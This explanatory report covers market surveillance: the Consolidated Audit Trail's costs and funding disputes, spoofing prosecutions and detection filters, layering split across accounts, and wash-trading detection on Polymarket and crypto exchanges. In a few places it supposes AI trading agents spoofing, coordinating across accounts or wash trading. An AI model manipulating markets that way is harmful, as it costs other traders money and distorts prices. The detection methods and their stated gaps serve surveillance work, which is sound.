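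The SEC has gradually yielded on how much personal data it requires. In 2020 it stopped requiring Social Security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it exempted the names, addresses and birth years of American individuals. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent, extended them to foreigners and companies, and let the exchanges delete the details they already held.

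Investigators can still follow a customer code across brokers, but they now have to ask a broker who the customer is. This slows an inquiry but preserves the evidence of a trading pattern. A coordination detector does not need names until it has found something suspicious.

In 2016 the SEC estimated that the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) would cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but the exchanges' initial budget for 2025 was over $248 million. Building it had cost more than $500 million by the time of a 2025 court ruling, according to the law firm Katten.

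Much of the increase came from the growth in trading messages. The 2016 plan projected about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024. Options quotes on a typical day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. Even at the 2025 budget, the CAT would cost less than $2 per million events at the 2024 volume, but the number of events makes the total large.

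To save money, the exchanges have proposed omitting options market makers' quotes from the audit trail, as noted in Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). That would remove a great deal of data with little bearing on most spoofing cases. But investigators exposed the Nasdaq dealers by studying market makers' quotes, and they would want the same kind of data if automated market makers kept options spreads wide. Each exchange could still keep its own quotes, but investigators would again have to combine them.

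The exchanges cut the CAT's 2026 budget to about $156 million, still nearly three times the original estimate. FINRA complains that four groups of affiliated exchanges hold 21 of the 27 votes on the CAT's governing committee, so they can impose costs on everyone else.

### The fight over who pays

In 2023 the SEC approved a funding plan that let exchanges pass their share of the CAT's cost to brokers. The American Securities Association and the trading firm Citadel Securities sued, and on 25 July 2025 a federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, struck down the plan as arbitrary and capricious. Katten reports that the judges criticised the SEC for relying on an outdated economic analysis and for letting exchanges shift the whole burden to brokers. The ruling left the CAT in place.

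Citadel Securities then asked the SEC to stop the CAT's operators from spending money they had collected under the old plan. *SEC Rejects Call To Halt Consolidated Audit Trail Spending* (Corso, 2026) reports that the SEC declined to act immediately in February 2026. *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* reports that the SEC approved a two-year replacement for that plan the following month. For each trade, the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker each pay a third of the CAT cost.

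The same two plaintiffs also challenged that plan. The brokers' main trade association, the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, supported them in SIFMA's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026). Twelve members of Congress, led by Cotton (2026), also supported them in *Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of Congress*. A separate lawsuit disputes whether the SEC had the authority to order the CAT's creation.

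### The CAT in late 2026

In April 2026 the SEC asked the public whether it should keep, change or replace the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). FINRA (2026), whose subsidiary operates the CAT, replied that the system is essential to market oversight. After the SEC received hundreds of comments, its chairman, Paul Atkins, said in August that the agency would restructure the CAT (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*).

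On 20 November, the SEC formally proposed to repeal Rule 613, take over the CAT from the exchanges and fund it with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would report substantially the same data, but directly to the SEC or an operator it appointed. Randall reports that the SEC expects to cut annual operating costs by more than $100 million.

The proposal would also require firms to keep most business clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal standard time, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The clocks of two compliant firms could therefore differ by as much as 100 milliseconds. That would rarely matter for an order that waited several minutes. But if two agents at different firms changed their quotes 20 milliseconds apart, the time stamps might not show which moved first, and so which might have been following the other.

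SIFMA (2026) and the American Securities Association support the transfer, although the association has long opposed the CAT's collection of personal data. Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wants the SEC to secure funding before it takes control, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog urges SEC to secure funding before taking control of trade-tracking system* (2026).

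Comments are due by 25 January 2027, and the SEC has given no date for a final rule. Until a rule is final, the exchanges still control the CAT, and the challenge to its interim funding remains a threat. The proposal would end the argument between exchanges and brokers over fees, but it would make the main record of American stock orders depend on Congress for its budget.

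## Cancellation statistics as evidence of spoofing, 2010-2020

In American futures markets, a spoofing case depends on what the trader intended when placing an order. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 banned spoofing by name and defined it as making a bid or offer "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". An audit trail can record every cancelled order, but not the trader's intent.

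Prosecutors therefore have to prove that the trader already meant to cancel when placing the order, but not that the order moved the price. A trader who places an order in good faith and changes their mind a millisecond later has not broken this law.

Honest traders also cancel most of their orders. Lawyers for Michael Coscia, the first person convicted under the spoofing ban, argued that high-frequency traders, whose programs trade in fractions of a second, cancel 98% of their orders. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit responded by contrasting spoofing with legal orders that cancel automatically. A fill-or-kill order, for example, is canceled unless all of it can trade at once, but the trader wants it to trade.

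A market maker may expect to cancel 98 quotes out of 100 and still be content for any of them to trade, whereas a spoofer wants none of the large orders to trade. Investigators can't observe this intent directly, but they can look at what the trader does when a trade becomes likely.

### What the numbers showed about Coscia

For about ten weeks from August 2011, Coscia's software placed a small order on one side of a futures market and much larger orders on the other. The large orders moved the price towards the small one. Once the small order traded, the software cancelled the large ones and did the same in reverse. A full round of buying and selling took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia placed more than 450,000 large orders and made $1.4 million. A jury convicted him in 2015, the judge sentenced him to three years in prison, and the Seventh Circuit upheld the conviction.

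Prosecutors charged him only for his trading on CME, but the jury also saw figures from a rival, the Intercontinental Exchange (ICE).

| Measure | Coscia's large orders or overall trading | Comparison |
|:---|:---|:---|
| Share of orders that traded, CME | 0.08% of large orders | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Share of orders that traded, ICE | 0.5% of large orders | About 52% of his small orders |
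| Large orders open for more than one second | 0.57% | 65% for other high-frequency traders |
| Average order size divided by average trade size | 1,592% | 91% to 264% for other traders |

The first two comparisons are especially useful because they are between Coscia's own large and small orders. Both came from the same software and went to the same markets, so neither speed nor a general tendency to cancel can explain the gap. Large orders might trade somewhat less often than small ones for innocent reasons, but on CME the difference was more than 400-fold. ICE's director of compliance testified that traders normally use orders of roughly one size, with one cancellation rate. Coscia was the only trader his team had examined from that period who used two sizes with completely different rates.

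The last measure was called the "order-to-trade ratio" at the trial, although it does not count cancellations. It divides a trader's average order size by their average trade size. Suppose a market maker sends 100 orders for 10 contracts each, and two of them trade in full. The average order and the average trade are both 10 contracts, so the ratio is 100% despite the 98 cancellations. Another trader sends equal numbers of orders for 5 and 55 contracts, and only the small ones trade. The average order is 30 contracts and the average trade is 5, so the ratio is 600%. A high ratio means the trader displays much larger orders than they tend to trade.

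In his defense, Coscia said he had noticed that more trading took place when one side of the market was larger than the other, and had built a program to use this pattern. His lawyers added that the large orders were real because anyone could have traded against them while they were open.

Testimony from Jeremiah Park, who designed the software, made that account hard to believe. Park said Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. He also said the software cancelled the large orders after a set time (usually milliseconds), once the small order had traded completely, or as soon as one of the large orders had partly traded.

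That last condition is hard to reconcile with wanting to trade. Someone who wants to buy 50 contracts does not usually cancel the rest of the order because the first few have been filled. When investigators asked why the small orders did not have the same condition, Coscia replied that this was just how the program worked.

The judges wrote that no single piece of circumstantial evidence necessarily establishes spoofing, and they relied on the statistics and Park's testimony together. The statistics showed that the large orders almost never traded, and the testimony showed that Coscia had asked for that result before the first order was placed.

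If a reinforcement-learning agent had learned the same habit, an investigator with access to it could run it in a simulated market and check whether it cancels large orders as soon as they begin to trade. But the ban applies to a person who intends to cancel, so the investigator would still have to connect the agent's habit to someone's intent.

### Limits on order-to-trade ratios

The European Union also regulates cancellations without asking about intent. Since January 2018 its main law on securities trading, MiFID II, has required exchanges to cap each member's ratio of unexecuted orders to transactions. After each trading session, the exchange applies this formula to each member's activity in each product:

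ratio = (total orders / total transactions) − 1

The rule applies the calculation to both the number of orders and their volume, and each exchange sets its own maximum. It mainly protects trading systems from floods of messages that could overload them, and it works differently from the ratio used at Coscia's trial.

Coscia's trading on ICE shows why such a cap is a poor spoofing detector. He placed 24,814 large orders and 6,782 small ones, and about 3,650 of them traded. Counting each order once, his ratio by number was about 7.7. A high-frequency trader who cancels 98 orders out of 100 has a ratio of 49, so a cap low enough to stop Coscia would also have stopped that trader.

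The two traders' ratios are closer when measured by volume. If all Coscia's small orders were for 5 contracts and all his large ones for 50, his ratio by volume was about 52. The other trader's is still 49 if all those orders were the same size. The EU formula also counts changes and cancellations as orders, which raises both figures. Coscia's small orders traded so often that the combined figures hid how rarely his large ones did, and the pattern became obvious only when investigators separated the small orders from the large ones.

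### Six filters for finding a spoofing order

Trial statistics describe months of trading by someone already under suspicion, whereas surveillance software has to pick out individual orders from everyone's trading. The simplest way to do this is to flag orders that meet every condition on a list. *Does High Frequency Market Manipulation Harm Market Quality?* (Brogaard, Li and Yang, 2023) derives six such conditions, or filters, from court cases that included Coscia's.

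Each filter tests a possible spoofing order against a "genuine" order from the same trader on the opposite side of the market. The method therefore needs data that identifies traders, at least by a code. It can match several spoofing orders to one genuine order, so it can also find some layering.

A hypothetical stock has a best bid of $30.00 and a best ask of $30.04. A spoofer bids for 100 shares at $29.99 and, 0.3 seconds later, offers 2,000 shares at $30.02. Other traders lower their prices, and 0.4 seconds after the large sell order, someone sells the spoofer the 100 shares. The spoofer cancels the large order 0.2 seconds later.

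Later, with the same prices in the book, an honest market maker bids for 500 shares at $30.01, then offers 500 at $30.03 0.1 seconds later. After another 0.5 seconds, a customer sells it 500 shares. The market maker takes the sale as a sign that the price may fall, so within 0.2 seconds it cancels its offer and posts a lower one.

| Filter for the sell order | Spoofer | Market maker |
|:---|:---|:---|
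| 1. The trader eventually cancels it | Pass | Pass |
| 2. Its price is below the best ask | Pass: $30.02 | Pass: $30.03 |
| 3. It arrives within one second after the buy order | Pass: 0.3 seconds | Pass: 0.1 seconds |
| 4. It is larger than the buy order | Pass: 2,000 against 100 | Fail: 500 against 500 |
| 5. The trader cancels it within one second after the buy order trades or disappears | Pass: 0.2 seconds | Pass: 0.2 seconds |
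| 6. The trader sells nothing in the second when it arrives | Pass | Pass |

The software flags the spoofer, and only the fourth filter keeps it from flagging the market maker too. If the market maker had already owned more of the stock than it wanted, it might have offered 600 shares instead of 500, and its order would have passed all six filters and been flagged. The sixth filter excludes market makers who happen to trade on both sides within the same second, which is more likely in a busy stock.

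### What the filters found in Canada

Brogaard and colleagues ran the filters on 127 Canadian stocks from May 2010 to July 2011, using regulatory data that identified each trader by a code instead of a name. They called a spoofing order successful if the matching genuine order traded. Attempted orders also included those where the trader cancelled the genuine order. The average stock had 128 attempted spoofing orders a day, of which about five were successful.

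Those averages come from a minority of very active days. On the median stock-day, the filters found four attempted orders and no successful ones. Overall, less than 4% of attempted spoofing orders succeeded. Spoofing may usually fail, or many of the "attempts" may come from market makers who withdrew both their quotes when the price moved.

To check whether they were just counting market making, the researchers measured it separately, using traders who bought and sold in similar amounts and kept orders open on both sides. More market making was associated with narrower spreads and steadier prices, while more successful spoofing was associated with the opposite. On days with 13 more successful spoofing orders than usual, the effective spread, a measure of what traders actually pay, was about 28% wider.

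This is reasonable evidence that the filters pick up something other than ordinary market making, but it does not show that any particular order was a spoof. The filters' detection and false alarm rates are unknown.

Brogaard and colleagues made the filters strict to keep market makers out, and they acknowledge that the result undercounts spoofing. The first filter excludes any spoofing order that traded by accident, and the one-second limits exclude spoofers who act more slowly.

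The second filter leaves out even more. When a stock's spread is one cent, the narrowest the rules allow, a sell order priced below the best ask trades immediately with the best bid, so it can't wait in the book and mislead anyone. The filters therefore find almost no spoofing in such stocks. They would also have missed the layering program of Navinder Sarao, the London futures trader, because it kept its sell orders above the best ask.

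### Does enforcement deter spoofing?

Brogaard and colleagues also used the Canadian data to test deterrence. Nearly half of the companies were listed in the United States as well, which put trading in their shares within the SEC's reach. The researchers identified 12 SEC announcements of charges or judgments over stock manipulation and compared the US-listed stocks with the others in the five days after each announcement.

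Successful spoofing in stocks with an American listing fell by 0.19 standard deviations relative to stocks without one, or about 2.4 orders per stock-day, roughly half the average. Traders who had just read about an SEC case seem to have been more careful for at least a few days.

The size of the effect is uncertain because it is estimated from only twelve announcements, and anything else that affected the American-listed stocks in those weeks would look like deterrence. One announcement concerned four people accused of inflating the share prices of tiny companies, which has little in common with high-frequency spoofing.

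The researchers then used the same announcements to estimate the harm from spoofing. They calculated that about 13 extra successful spoofing orders a day widen the effective spread by 65%, even though the genuine trades matched to spoofing orders made up only about 0.1% of trading volume. The announcements may also have discouraged other kinds of manipulation, in which case the estimate includes the harm from those too.

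A second test adds little to the first. It showed a larger fall after the Senate passed its version of Dodd-Frank on 20 May 2010, but the data begin on 3 May, so the period before the vote is just 13 trading days and includes the flash crash and its aftermath. In addition, Dodd-Frank's explicit spoofing ban covers futures, not stocks.

Any such deterrence depends on traders learning about enforcement and fearing it. A reinforcement-learning agent that sees only prices and profits would not react to an SEC announcement. Its operators would have to react by retraining it or restricting its orders.

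Some traders also kept spoofing even though they knew it was banned. Michael Nowak ran the precious metals desk at JPMorgan Chase. In January 2012, six months after the futures ban took effect, he described another trader's old spoofing methods in a message to a competitor and added that this was "totally not allowed to do these days". He and his traders went on to spoof thousands more times.

### Eight years of spoofing by hand at JPMorgan

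In September 2020 JPMorgan agreed to pay $920 million to settle US investigations into its trading, the largest sanction for spoofing at the time (Schoenberg and Robinson, 2020, *JP Morgan will pay record settlement to resolve ‘spoofing’ case*). The CFTC (2020) found that traders on two desks, including the heads of both, had placed hundreds of thousands of spoofing orders between 2008 and 2016.

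The bank admitted in the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020) that ten traders had spoofed in gold, silver, platinum and palladium futures, costing others in the market at least $206 million. It also admitted that five more had spoofed in US Treasury bonds, notes and futures, costing others at least $106 million. Under the agreement, prosecutors held back criminal charges for three years while the bank met certain conditions.

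Prosecutors gave precise times for many of the orders, so some can be tested against the six filters. In six examples from 2008 to 2012, the traders placed their first spoofing order between two seconds and more than four minutes after the genuine one. All six fail the third filter, which allows a gap of at most one second. Four also fail the fourth filter, because the traders layered many orders, each the same size as the genuine one.

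Brogaard and colleagues designed their filters for high-speed trading in stocks, so they would predictably miss people trading futures by hand. The ratio of order size to trade size that stood out at Coscia's trial might not have helped much either. It compares single orders with single trades, and these traders often divided a large false signal into orders of ordinary size. The Department of Justice noted that this layering was harder to detect than one big order. Two traders brought the technique to JPMorgan when it bought the investment bank Bear Stearns in 2008, and it spread across the metals desk.

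Detailed order data could still have revealed an unusual pattern. One morning in January 2012, Gregg Smith, one of those two traders, was selling gold for a hedge fund and having trouble finding buyers. After the client complained, Smith began layering buy orders. Over about 50 minutes, he placed orders to buy 2,661 contracts, of which 3% traded, and orders to sell 6,586, of which 16% traded.

That difference is far smaller than in Coscia's case. However, 94% of Smith's sell orders were iceberg orders, which display only part of their true size, compared with 3% of his buy orders. He hid the size of his orders on the side where he wanted to trade and showed it on the other. A trader can have good reasons to use iceberg orders, but fewer reasons to use them on only one side of the market. A detector that compares only the amount traded on each side would miss this pattern.

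### What finally exposed it

According to the CFTC, JPMorgan had warnings of spoofing from its own surveillance alerts, from CME and CFTC inquiries, and from one of its traders, who reported misconduct internally. The bank dismissed a metals trader in 2014 in connection with an inquiry into his trading, but the spoofing continued for another two years. Early in the official investigation, the bank gave answers that misled the CFTC, and it could not give prosecutors a complete list of its traders' identification codes.

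The CFTC did not announce what prompted its investigation. According to the legal news service JD Supra, the agency later credited new data-analysis technology with helping it bring its three largest spoofing cases, including this one. Better data analysis therefore seems to have contributed, though the agency was praising technology it had invested in.

Traders' confessions supplied evidence that cancellation data could not. JPMorgan metals trader John Edmonds pleaded guilty in October 2018 and his colleague Christian Trunz in August 2019, according to the Department of Justice, and both agreed to cooperate with the CFTC. Trunz told the court that spoofing had been rampant on the desk for nearly a decade and that other traders had taught him how to do it, the magazine Financial Advisor reported. Nasdaq dealers had learned to avoid odd-eighth quotes in much the same way. JPMorgan suspended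 the remaining metals traders under investigation only after Trunz's plea.

Investigators also had the desk's messages. In February 2009 Trunz warned a salesperson in London that the large bids in the gold market were Smith's, and that Smith was trying to sell. The salesperson replied that it had worked. Investigators could match such messages to the order record to show what a trader wanted while the orders were open.

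### American enforcement from 2020 to late 2026

In 2022, a Chicago jury convicted Nowak and Smith of spoofing and fraud. The CFTC had sued both men in 2019, and that case ended in consent orders, or court-enforced settlements. Smith had to pay $200,000 and accept a three-year trading ban, and Nowak had to pay $150,000 and accept a six-month ban, according to the financial news site FastBull.

The law firm Paul, Weiss noted in its review of 2025 that the CFTC's leaders had set out to end what they called "regulation by enforcement", the use of prosecutions to create new policy. That December the agency agreed to drop a case accusing Logista Advisors, an energy trading firm, and its chief executive of a continuous pattern of spoofing in early 2020. A&O Shearman's *CFTC Agrees To Dismiss With Prejudice Spoofing Action Against Energy Trading Firm* (2025) reports that the dismissal was with prejudice,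 so the CFTC cannot bring the same claims again.

In March 2026 the CFTC's enforcement director, David Miller, still listed market abuse, including spoofing and wash trading, among five priorities, according to Clifford Chance's *CFTC Enforcement Director Outlines Enforcement Priorities, Addresses Prediction Market Insider Trading* (2026). Miller also described exchanges as the first line of defence.

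In May 2026, the CFTC settled another spoofing case with Sidney Lebental, who had run a Treasuries trading desk at a global bank. Bloomberg Law's *New York Trader to Pay CFTC $200,000 Over Alleged Spoofing* (2026) reported that Lebental agreed to pay $200,000 and stop trading for a month, without admitting or denying the findings. The trading had taken place more than six years earlier, and he had already settled with FINRA over suspect Treasury orders in 2024, according to the news site BeInCrypto.

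The sums are small, but the case is hard for any detector that studies one market at a time. According to the CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)*, Lebental spoofed about 50 times between January and September 2019. He most often placed the spoofing order in Treasury bond futures and the genuine order in the bonds themselves, whose price moves closely with the futures. The six filters look for both orders in the same stock, and the Consolidated Audit Trail covers neither bonds nor futures. But CME ran both platforms Lebental used, so one company had the records of both orders.

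## Finding one trader behind many accounts, 2013-2026

Sidney Lebental, whom the CFTC accused of spoofing across two Treasury markets, placed both halves of each scheme himself. A group can split the same scheme between accounts with different registered owners. A detector that compares only orders from the same trader then finds no match. Surveillance staff first have to work out that the accounts are acting together, and they would face the same problem with a group of AI agents.

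### What an exchange can block

The simplest case is a trader whose new order is about to trade with their own waiting order. Exchanges can stop this with self-match prevention, a check in the software that pairs buyers with sellers (the matching engine). On CME, a firm registers an identification number and attaches it to its orders. When two orders with the same number are about to trade, the engine cancels the waiting order unless the firm has asked it to cancel the new one, according to CME Group's *CME Globex Self-Match Prevention*.

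For example, one program at a fund might be bidding $30.00 for 200 shares when another program at the fund offers 200 shares at that price. The engine cancels the bid, and the offer trades with the next buyer at $30.00 or waits in the book.

This would stop many accidental self-matches, including those that a language-model trader makes within one account. But firms choose whether to use it, and it works only between orders sent through the same executing firm, JD Supra reports. It also lets through orders that traders enter before the market opens and that match at the opening, as CME Group (2016) told the CFTC. The largest gap is that the engine compares only numbers, and two accounts registered to different people carry different numbers even if one person controls both.

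An exchange can still punish wash trades that it failed to block. CME Group's rule against them covers accounts with common beneficial ownership, meaning the same person ultimately gains or loses from both. CME Group can infer intent if a trader reasonably should have known that the orders would produce a wash trade. Tanius Technology ran several strategies that kept trading with one another in Treasury bond futures. It had built software to prevent this but had not applied it consistently, and a disciplinary panel fined the firm $95,000, according to FX News Group's *CME Group fines Tanius Technology for alleged violations of CBOT rules*.

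The same standard could apply to a firm whose AI agents repeatedly trade with each other, even without proof that anyone intended to create fake volume, but it would not apply to agents whose separate owners had no arrangement with each other.

### A layering scheme split between accounts

The U.S. Department of Justice called its case against Aleksandr Milrud, a Canadian, the first federal securities fraud prosecution involving layering. From about January 2013, he recruited traders, mostly in China and Korea, gave them accounts and technology, and shared their profits, according to the SEC (2015). Each trader had at least two accounts, one for layering, which Milrud called "the dirty work", and another for trading at the prices that resulted.

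The criminal complaint, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Aleksandr Milrud* (2015), gives an example from 27 August 2014 in shares of Baxter, a healthcare company. Two different offshore entities owned the accounts. In about 35 seconds, one of Milrud's traders placed and then cancelled these orders:

| | Layering account | Profit account |
|:---|:---|:---|
| Orders | Sell about 8,700 shares, at prices falling from $75.32 to $75.25 | Buy 5,200 shares at $75.25 |
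| Shares traded | 200 | 1,807 |
| Share of order volume that traded | About 2% | About 35% |

The trader then did the same in reverse. The whole episode lasted a few minutes and made about $54.

The six spoofing filters that Brogaard and colleagues used in Canada pair a suspicious order with a genuine one under the same trader's code, so they would have found no pair here. The profit account looked like an ordinary buyer. The layering account cancelled nearly all its orders but made only $4 in the first half of the episode, so an analyst checking whether it had profited from its cancellations would have found almost nothing.

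Investigators learned of the scheme from a brokerage owner whom Milrud had asked for help and who was already cooperating with law enforcement. Milrud later demonstrated the trading live on a laptop that the FBI had set up to record everything. Investigators then confirmed the scheme by obtaining the trading records for the accounts on the screen and finding the same orders.

He pleaded guilty, received five years of probation and forfeited $285,000, the SEC (2022) reported when its own case ended. Avalon FA, a trading firm that used mostly foreign day traders, lasted longer, making $21 million from layering over about six years, according to SEC Actions' *SEC Prevails in Manipulation Case*. It traded through an account at a single New York broker, Lek Securities, which could see both halves of the scheme and was also sued by the SEC.

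### Linking accounts by identifiers and timing

Analysts usually start with details that accounts have in common, such as a postal address, a bank account or a computer's internet address. They link each matching pair and follow the links outward. If accounts 1 and 2 share a bank account, and accounts 2 and 3 share a computer, all three become a candidate group. Rare details deserve more weight than common ones, because thousands of honest customers may use one university's internet address.

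Milrud's traders logged in from different computers and internet addresses, which he said got them past some automated checks. They could not space out the accounts' activity, because the scheme worked only if both accounts acted within seconds of each other.

An analyst can use timing by comparing how often two accounts act together with how often they would by chance. Suppose each account is active in 5% of the 390 minutes in an American trading day. If the accounts are unrelated, both should be active in 0.25% of those minutes, or about one minute a day, so fifteen shared minutes a day would stand out.

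A wide search will still turn up coincidences. Ten thousand accounts make about 50 million pairs, so a test that wrongly flags one unrelated pair in a million would flag about 50 of them. Honest accounts can also look coordinated because they respond to the same events. When a price moves, market makers change their quotes within a fraction of a second of one another, so suspicious accounts should be compared with others that trade the same stock at the same busy moments.

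One of Milrud's accounts repeatedly cancelled orders on the opposite side from the other's trades. This pattern is more specific than shared timing, which two market makers would also show if they often traded in the same market. They would have no reason to split the cancelled orders and the trades between them this way day after day.

### Trades that lead back to the start

Wash traders have to trade with one another, so a record of who traded with whom can expose them. Analysts draw this record as a graph, with a point for each account and an arrow from seller to buyer for each trade. In this invented example, four accounts make five trades at the same price.

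| Trade | Seller | Buyer | Shares |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|---:|
| 1 | A | B | 300 |
| 2 | B | C | 200 |
| 3 | B | D | 100 |
| 4 | C | D | 200 |
| 5 | D | A | 300 |

Account A sold 300 shares to account B. B sold 200 of them to C and 100 to D, C sold its 200 to D, and D sold all 300 back to A. Each account ended with the position it started with, but the market reported a volume of 1,100 shares. No two accounts traded back and forth, so a search for reversed trades between pairs would miss this.

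Victor and Weintraud developed software to find such closed cycles (*Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges*, 2021). *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes its two steps. The software first finds groups of accounts in which a path of arrows leads from every account to every other. Within each group, it then searches a fixed period for sets of trades that leave every account's position unchanged to within 1% of the average trade size.

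An outsider can easily disrupt the method by accident. If an outsider, E, buys D's 300 shares before A does, no arrow leads back to A and the software finds no cycle, even though the first four trades are unchanged.

A search that looks only for closed cycles of trades can also flag honest traders. Market makers try not to hold large positions, so in a quiet market several of them may pass the same shares around and finish the day with none. Their trades with outside customers help to tell them apart from wash traders, but the search ignores those trades.

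### Scoring the company a trader keeps

Sirolly and three colleagues at Columbia University and Barnard College built a method that uses those outside trades and does not need a complete cycle. They tested it on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. Customers trade through wallets, accounts on a public blockchain that do not show the owner's name, and one person can open thousands.

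Polymarket has blocked wallets from trading with themselves since April 2023. But in the period studied, it charged no trading fees and did not verify identities, and many users expected it to reward active wallets with a new token. Anyone with many wallets therefore had a reason to trade between them.

Each wallet gets a starting score between 0 and 1. The score is the share of the wallet's volume that came from markets where it closed a position at least once, which means it traded away at least 99.5% of what it had built up. The software then repeats this calculation for every wallet until the scores settle:

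new score = ½ × (starting score + average score of trading partners)

The average gives more weight to partners the wallet traded with more. Finally, the software flags trades between two wallets that both score above a cut-off. It chooses a cut-off between 0.8 and 0.99 for each market so that the flagged wallets trade as little as possible with everyone else.

Two wallets that always close their positions and trade only with each other both score 1. If a market maker also closes every position but its customers all buy and hold, the customers start at 0, and the scores settle at ⅔ for the market maker and ⅓ for the customers, well below any cut-off.

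The formula also gives a score of 0.8, the lowest possible cut-off, to two market makers who do half their trading with each other and half with customers who hold. To reach 0.9, they would have to do about 78% of their trading with each other.

This protection fails if everyone in a market closes every position, because everyone then scores 1 and the software flags all trading, including honest trading. On Polymarket, about a third of volume fell outside positions that wallets had opened and then closed, because many people hold a contract until the event is decided. A stock market full of AI day traders that sell everything by evening would need a different starting score.

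### How much of Polymarket's volume was real?

Sirolly and colleagues applied the method to 67.7 million trades made by 1.33 million wallets from November 2022 to 12 October 2025. It flagged 24.2% of all shares traded. The weekly percentage peaked at nearly 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and was back at about 20% in early October. If the same cut-off were used for all markets, the overall percentage would be 18% with a cut-off of 0.99 and 29% with a cut-off of 0.9.

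These figures count shares, some of which cost a fraction of a cent. In a market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's presidential election, wallets traded 326.5 million shares worth only $2.6 million, and the software flagged 98.5% of that volume. Wash trading on this scale may distort a ranking by volume much more than it distorts the money at stake.

Nobody has a list of Polymarket's true wash trades, so the detection rate and the false alarm rate are unknown. Fortune (2025) reported that the researchers stress that their figures are estimates. They found some support in data the software had not used. Among wallets that closed positions, 44% of those scoring at least 0.9 typically did so within a minute, compared with 6% of those scoring below 0.8.

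Transfers of money between wallets are stronger evidence. The researchers traced one network back to a wallet that had sent about 5,000 digital dollars to each of six others within four hours. The network grew to 1,028 wallets, which traded 792 million shares and lost only $511 between them. The software flagged 99.9% of the trading inside the network. *Beyond the Surface* (2023), an earlier study of markets for digital collectibles, similarly reports that adding links between accounts to the trading graph uncovered many more suspicious cases.

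However, Sirolly and colleagues chose groups to trace that already looked suspicious, so the transfers show that the software catches conspicuous groups but provide little evidence of how many honest wallets it flags.

The researchers also ran a version of Victor and Weintraud's cycle search on the same trades. It found 26.5% of the volume that the scoring method had flagged, while the scoring method found 80.5% of what the cycle search had flagged. But in one group of 890 wallets, the cycle search flagged 72% of the volume traded within the group, compared with 9% for the scoring method. The scoring method flagged nothing in a different group of 1,816 wallets, whose central wallet never fully closed its position while trading with the others.

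The disagreement is harder to settle for the two largest markets, on whether Donald Trump or Kamala Harris would win the 2024 election. The scoring method flagged nothing there because no cut-off separated suspicious wallets cleanly from the rest, but the research firm Chaos Labs had estimated that about a third of the trading on the presidential race was probably wash trading. The method may be least able to detect wash trading or rule it out in busy markets with many honest traders.

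### Screens for invented volume

Most exchanges do not publish who made each trade, so outside researchers can see only its time, price and size. In *Crypto Wash Trading* (2021), Cong, Li and colleagues looked for fake volume using only trade sizes. They collected 448 million trades in four cryptocurrencies on 29 exchanges between July and November 2019. Three of the exchanges held a New York licence. The other 26 had looser supervision or none, and had a motive to exaggerate their volume because the popular website CoinMarketCap ranked exchanges by the volume they reported.

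Their first test uses Benford's law, which predicts how often each digit from 1 to 9 appears at the start of a number:

share of numbers starting with d = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

About 30.1% of the sizes should start with 1, 17.6% with 2 and only 4.6% with 9. The pattern appears in many quantities that grow by percentages. An amount has to double to get from 1 to 2 but grow by only 11% to get from 9 to 10, so it spends more time starting with 1. A program that picked sizes evenly between 1 and 10 would produce each first digit about 11% of the time.

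The second test checks for round trade sizes, which people tend to prefer. On one licensed exchange, trades of exactly 0.02 bitcoin made up 16.4% of trades between 0.015 and 0.025 bitcoin, while the most common unrounded size in that range made up 2.5%.

The third concerns the largest 10% of trades. In ordinary markets, the share of trades larger than some size x falls roughly in proportion to x^−α, where α is between 1 and 2. If α is 1.5, trades above $2 million are about 35% as common as trades above $1 million. An α outside this range counts as a failure.

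The licensed exchanges passed every test. Among the 16 least-visited unlicensed exchanges, half failed the first-digit test for at least one currency, and ten failed more than 65% of all their tests.

Cong and colleagues estimated fake volume by using the licensed exchanges to work out how much unrounded trading normally accompanies round trading. In a simplified example, licensed exchanges have $70 of unrounded trades for every $30 of round ones. An exchange that reports $10 of round trades should have about $23 of unrounded ones. If it reports $90 of unrounded trades, the extra $67, about two-thirds of its $100 total volume, is probably fake.

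By this method, an average of 77.5% of the volume on unlicensed exchanges was fake. A separate estimate based on first digits put it at 16.3%. The first-digit estimate is a lower bound, since it misses fake trades whose sizes happen to follow Benford's law. The 77.5% estimate could be too high, because legitimate trading programs also use unrounded sizes, and the unlicensed exchanges may have had more of those programs. Both estimates point to a serious problem, but they are too far apart to support a precise figure.

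### Testing the screens on a leaked record

In 2014, hackers leaked the internal records of Mt. Gox, once the largest bitcoin exchange. The records included a code for the trader on each side of every trade, which provided a rare chance to check these screens. Aloosh and Li (2023), in *Direct Evidence of Bitcoin Wash Trading*, found 115,275 trades between June 2011 and May 2013 in which the buyer and the seller had the same code. These made up 2.1% of trades and 1.4% of volume.

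Aloosh and Li then ran each screen separately on the self-matches and on all the other trades. The first-digit test worked. Its chi-squared statistic, which measures the distance from Benford's law, was 69.7 for the self-matches and 7.9 for the rest, and values above about 15.5 are statistically significant. The round-size test also worked, once they had adjusted what counted as a round size for small and large trades.

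The third test gave the opposite of the expected result. The self-matches had exponents of 1.58 and 1.88, depending on the estimation method, which are inside the supposedly honest range, while the other trades had exponents of 2.05 and 2.67, which are outside it. On this evidence, investigators should not rely on the size distribution of the largest trades.

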